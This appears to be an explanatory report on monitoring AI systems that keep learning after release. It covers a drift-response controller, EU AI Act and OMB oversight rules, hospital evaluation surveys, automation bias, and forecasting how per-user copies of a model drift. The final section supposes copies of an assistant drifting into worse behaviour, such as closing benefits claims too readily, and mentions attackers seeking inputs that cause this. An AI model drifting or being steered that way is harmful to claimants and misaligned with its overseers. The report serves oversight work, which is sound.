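| Recalibrate the model's stated confidence | 0.2 |
| Hand selected cases to a person or another fallback | 0.3 |
| Adapt the model to recent unlabelled inputs | 1.0 |
| Roll back | 1.5 |
| Retrain | 12.0 |
| Ask for verified labels | 0.05 each |

The controller watches how far recent inputs have moved from a reference set, how unsure the model has become, and how well its confidence matches its accuracy on labelled cases. From these signals it estimates the probability $b(d)$ of each of four situations $d$: no drift, a changed mix of inputs, changed correct answers, or a change confined to one group. It then scores each action $a$:

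$$\text{score}(a) = \sum_d b(d)\,G(d,a) - \lambda\,c(a) - \gamma\,V(a).$$

Here $G(d,a)$ is the expected benefit of the action in that situation, $c(a)$ is its cost, and $V(a)$ penalizes actions that would leave the system running without proof that it is safe. The constants $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ weight the cost and the safety penalty.

The best action depends on the diagnosis. Suppose that adapting brings a benefit of 3 if the mix of inputs has changed but does harm of 1 if the correct answers have changed, while recalibrating brings benefits of 0.5 and 0.4 in those two cases. Neither helps if nothing has changed. With $\lambda = 1$ and no safety penalty, a 70% chance of changed inputs and a 20% chance of changed answers give adapting a score of $2.1 - 0.2 - 1 = 0.9$ and recalibrating 0.23. If the two probabilities swap, adapting falls to $-1.1$ and recalibrating scores higher, at 0.18.

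A separate safety check can overrule these scores. The controller requests labels for a random sample of recent cases and calculates an upper limit on the error rate. If the limit is above 20%, it immediately hands cases over and schedules a rollback or retraining, with a minimum wait between these large interventions.

This check needs many labels. If the model gets 10% of 100 sampled cases wrong, a simple formula for a single check puts the upper limit on its error rate at about 22%, so the controller would hand cases over even though the error rate is probably well below 20%. With 200 cases and the same share wrong, the limit falls to 18.7%. Limits that stay valid under repeated checks require even more cases.

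Lamaakal and colleagues tested the controller on streams of images, with labels that arrived 50 steps late. The table shows the results on tissue images from a series of hospitals.

| Method | Total cost | Safety violations | Steps to detect drift | Steps to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise an alarm only | 3.2 | 46 | 22 | 210 |
| Abstain when unsure | 9.8 | 14 | 24 | 160 |
| Controller without safety check | 18.7 | 7 | 19 | 98 |
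| Controller with safety check | 24.6 | 0 | 20 | 62 |
| Retrain on a schedule | 41.5 | 9 | 35 | 96 |
| Adapt constantly | 58.0 | 3 | 18 | 74 |

The alarm-only system detected the drift almost as early as the full controller but took more than three times as long to recover, so most of the difference arose after detection. The safety check added 5.9 units and removed all seven violations. On a harder stream, which moved between photographs, sketches and paintings, the full controller had one violation and the alarm-only system had 63.

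These results depend on the costs the researchers assigned to each action. They set the cost of handing over cases at a fortieth of the cost of retraining, which is far too low for an office short of caseworkers. The four situations also don't include a broken feed, so the controller might treat missing pages as a new mix of claims and adapt the model to them. An automatic controller could reasonably pause learning or hand over cases, but a person should look at the raw inputs before it retrains anything.

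### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act splits responsibility between the provider, which supplies a high-risk system, and the deployer, which uses it. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current rules on human oversight. The provider has to build the system so that the people overseeing it can:

- understand its limits and detect anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
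- interpret an output correctly, and ignore or reverse it
- halt the system safely, with a stop button or something similar.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. It must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and, where it controls the input data, make sure the data are relevant and representative. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk under the Act, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay.

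The office must also keep any system logs it controls for at least six months. That minimum is too short for slow outcomes. If a benefits appeal takes eight months, the office could delete the record of a decision before learning that it was wrong.

Under *Article 72* of the EU AI Act, the provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, following a written plan. The European Commission must publish guidance and a template for these plans by 2 September 2027. A recital to the Act, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes this monitoring as key to addressing risks from systems that continue to learn after release.

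These duties are law but don't apply yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, the deployer's duties start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits decisions and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The National Law Review notes that the first group's deadline was originally 2 August 2026.

The split between provider and deployer could leave gaps. A deployer sees the mistakes first but may not know that the model changed, and the provider, who does know, may never see the mistakes. Laux and Ruschemeier examine a similar imbalance in responsibility for automation bias in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. The Act requires providers to enable awareness of the bias, but a caseworker can know about it and still approve the assistant's suggestion without reading the file.

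### US federal agencies

American agencies already work under such rules, which the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set out in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). The strictest requirements cover high-impact AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to services. OMB presumes that AI used this way to decide federal benefits is high-impact.

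Before using high-impact AI, an agency must test it and assess its impact. A reviewer who took no part in development checks the assessment, and a named official signs to accept the risk. Once the system is in use, the agency must monitor the system, its data and its context for changes. It must also train operators, provide suitable human oversight, give affected people access to human review and appeal where appropriate, and take feedback from users. If a use doesn't comply, the agency must discontinue it safely.

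Each agency's chief AI officer oversees this work and can waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or seriously obstruct critical operations. The officer must renew each waiver every year and report it to OMB. Small, short pilots are exempt if the officer certifies them.

Impact assessments must include plans for reassessment after a "significant modification", which OMB defines as a change that alters the AI's impact enough to make earlier evaluations misleading. This definition suits learning systems because it is based on the effect of a change. Because small updates can add up, an agency should compare the current version with the one it last assessed.

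Both recent administrations contributed to the rules. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces them to a decade of advocacy in civil society, industry and academia, which led to the Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply, and FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* shows mixed results. The news site contacted 28 agencies. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that did not comply. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported on its safeguards for 90 high-impact uses, including tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. It moved four others back to development or retired them. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory listed the monitoring protocols as still in progress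 and the independent review as incomplete. Several departments, including Homeland Security and Justice, had posted no update.

Other agencies reclassified their systems instead of changing them. The Department of Energy reclassified two general-purpose Copilot tools as not high-impact, which exempted them from the requirements. This may have been correct, since an office assistant isn't necessarily used to make decisions about people. But reclassification also ends the duty to monitor, so it deserves as much scrutiny as a waiver. Similarly, in August the government's personnel agency advised that AI supporting the evaluation of job applicants likely falls outside the high-impact category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026).

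### How many hospitals check their models

Hospitals provide better figures on everyday practice. A *Health Affairs* study of US hospitals, summarised by the University of Minnesota School of Public Health, found that about 65% used predictive models. Of those, 61% had evaluated the models for accuracy and 44% for bias. MedTech Dive adds that 79% of the hospitals with models had some from their electronic records supplier. Hospitals that built their own models were more likely to test them locally.

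A newer federal survey gives better figures. ASTP (2025), the health department's technology policy office, found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. Healthcare Dive reports that 82% of the hospitals using it had evaluated it for accuracy, 74% for bias, and 79% had evaluated or monitored it after introducing it. If the 79% covers all hospitals using predictive AI, about 56% of all hospitals had it and evaluated or monitored some of it after introducing it.

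Part of the rise from 61% to 82% may come from differences in how the two surveys counted evaluations. The newer figures also include hospitals that checked only a few of their models, and ASTP found that fewer hospitals checked most or all of them. Several groups shared responsibility for evaluation in three-quarters of hospitals, which can bring in more expertise but also makes it easier for each group to assume that another is doing the checks.

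### Too many alarms and too much trust

Suppose the benefits office takes 50 measurements a day, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm. It will get about 180 false alarms a year. If there are four real faults a year, about one alarm in 50 is real, and the analyst will soon stop taking the alarms seriously.

The office can reduce the number of alarms by setting thresholds according to harm and using sequential tests. It can also group alarms that probably share a cause, because a broken scanner may set off ten at once but needs only one investigation. It should still record each measurement separately, since the pattern across them helps with diagnosis.

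Over-reliance is harder to see because it distorts the measurements. The office rolls back the assistant if caseworkers overturn 8% of its decisions in a week. If caseworkers catch only 60% of its mistakes, the true error rate is already about 13% when the rule takes effect. If they trust the assistant more and catch only 30%, the share they overturn halves at the same error rate, and the assistant appears to have improved.

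As one remedy, the office can plant claims with known errors among those caseworkers review, while making sure that these claims never lead to a real decision. If caseworkers catch 12 of 20, the office can estimate that they catch about 60% of such mistakes. That estimate could be off by about 21 percentage points, so the office should combine several months of results. It should also vary the planted errors, or caseworkers will learn to recognise them.

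### Suppliers that change models, and too few staff

An organisation that rents a model may get no warning before the model changes. Guan and colleagues cite a study in which researchers asked GPT-4 questions from a radiology exam and repeated them several months later. Its answers differed 25.5% of the time. Some of this variation may have been ordinary randomness, which a customer can measure by asking every question twice on the same day.

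The customer can also ask for a contract that requires the supplier to give notice of changes and to keep the old version available while the customer tests the new one. If the supplier refuses, running the same set of questions every day will at least reveal large changes. OMB tells agencies that can't inspect a model to query it, or to give the supplier test data and get the results back. Handing over test data is riskier because the supplier could train on it, and OMB advises agencies to check for that.

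Staff time limits how much monitoring and intervention administrators can do. If a hospital verifies 100 cases a month for each of ten models and each case takes 15 minutes, staff spend 250 hours a month on verification, which is more than one full-time job. Healthcare Dive reports that only 56% of rural hospitals use predictive AI, compared with 81% of urban ones, and mentions the work of managing these tools as one difficulty.

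Small hospitals could share reviewers and a reference set. Each would still need some cases of its own, because a model can work well across a region but badly on one hospital's patients. A hospital that can't afford even this should at least turn off the model's learning, so that it only has to watch for changes in the world.

### When one system becomes many

The problem grows if every user's copy learns separately. Suppose 300 caseworkers each have their own copy of the assistant. Each copy handles about 27 claims a month, but only one every two months has conflicting documents. A copy could stop referring such claims, and administrators couldn't tell from that copy's results for a very long time.

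The office can test every copy on the 200 reference claims because their answers are already known. But a general-purpose assistant has too many possible tasks and too many users for anyone to test every copy after every change. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore propose a two-part method for studying the paths that copies can take as they learn.

Before release, evaluators put many copies of the system through long simulated histories. They write some of the histories themselves, including hostile ones, and use simulated users to produce others. In some runs, the system chooses its own next task. At regular intervals, the evaluators switch off learning, test each copy's abilities and tendencies, and then resume the run. The tests show roughly what behaviour ordinary use or deliberate manipulation can produce.

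The evaluators then use these histories to train a forecasting model. Given a copy's current state and possible next interactions, the model predicts how the copy will behave afterwards. Once the system is in use, if the model predicts that a copy will start closing claims too readily, an administrator could pause that copy's learning before any claimant suffers.

Pacchiardi and colleagues doubt that this will always work. Learning systems may be chaotic, meaning that tiny differences grow rapidly. If the gap between two nearly identical copies doubles every session, it grows about 1,000-fold in ten sessions. Measuring a copy's starting state 1,000 times more precisely would then extend a useful forecast by only ten sessions.

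A system may also have several attractors, which are patterns of behaviour that copies settle into and rarely leave. Suppose evaluators simulate 1,000 users and every copy settles into good behaviour. Even if the simulated users are a fair sample of real ones, up to 0.3% of copies could still settle into worse behaviour, at the 95% confidence level. With 100,000 users, that is up to 300 copies. An attacker can also search for the unusual inputs that cause the worse behaviour.

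One pair of diverging copies can reveal chaos, and one bad outcome can reveal another attractor, but no number of good simulations can prove that neither exists. Researchers don't yet know whether these problems are common in real systems. Pacchiardi and colleagues want to find out, starting with today's chatbots and their memory features.

They also suggest designing systems to be easier to forecast. An update rule can be contractive, so that differences between copies shrink over time. The provider can limit how much experience a copy accumulates, or install a circuit breaker that pauses or reverses learning when forecasts become unreliable. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative would add automatic retesting whenever a system moves too far from the version that evaluators tested. For the benefits office, the simplest safeguard is to reset every copy to the approved version each month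 and keep only the lessons that a caseworker has checked.
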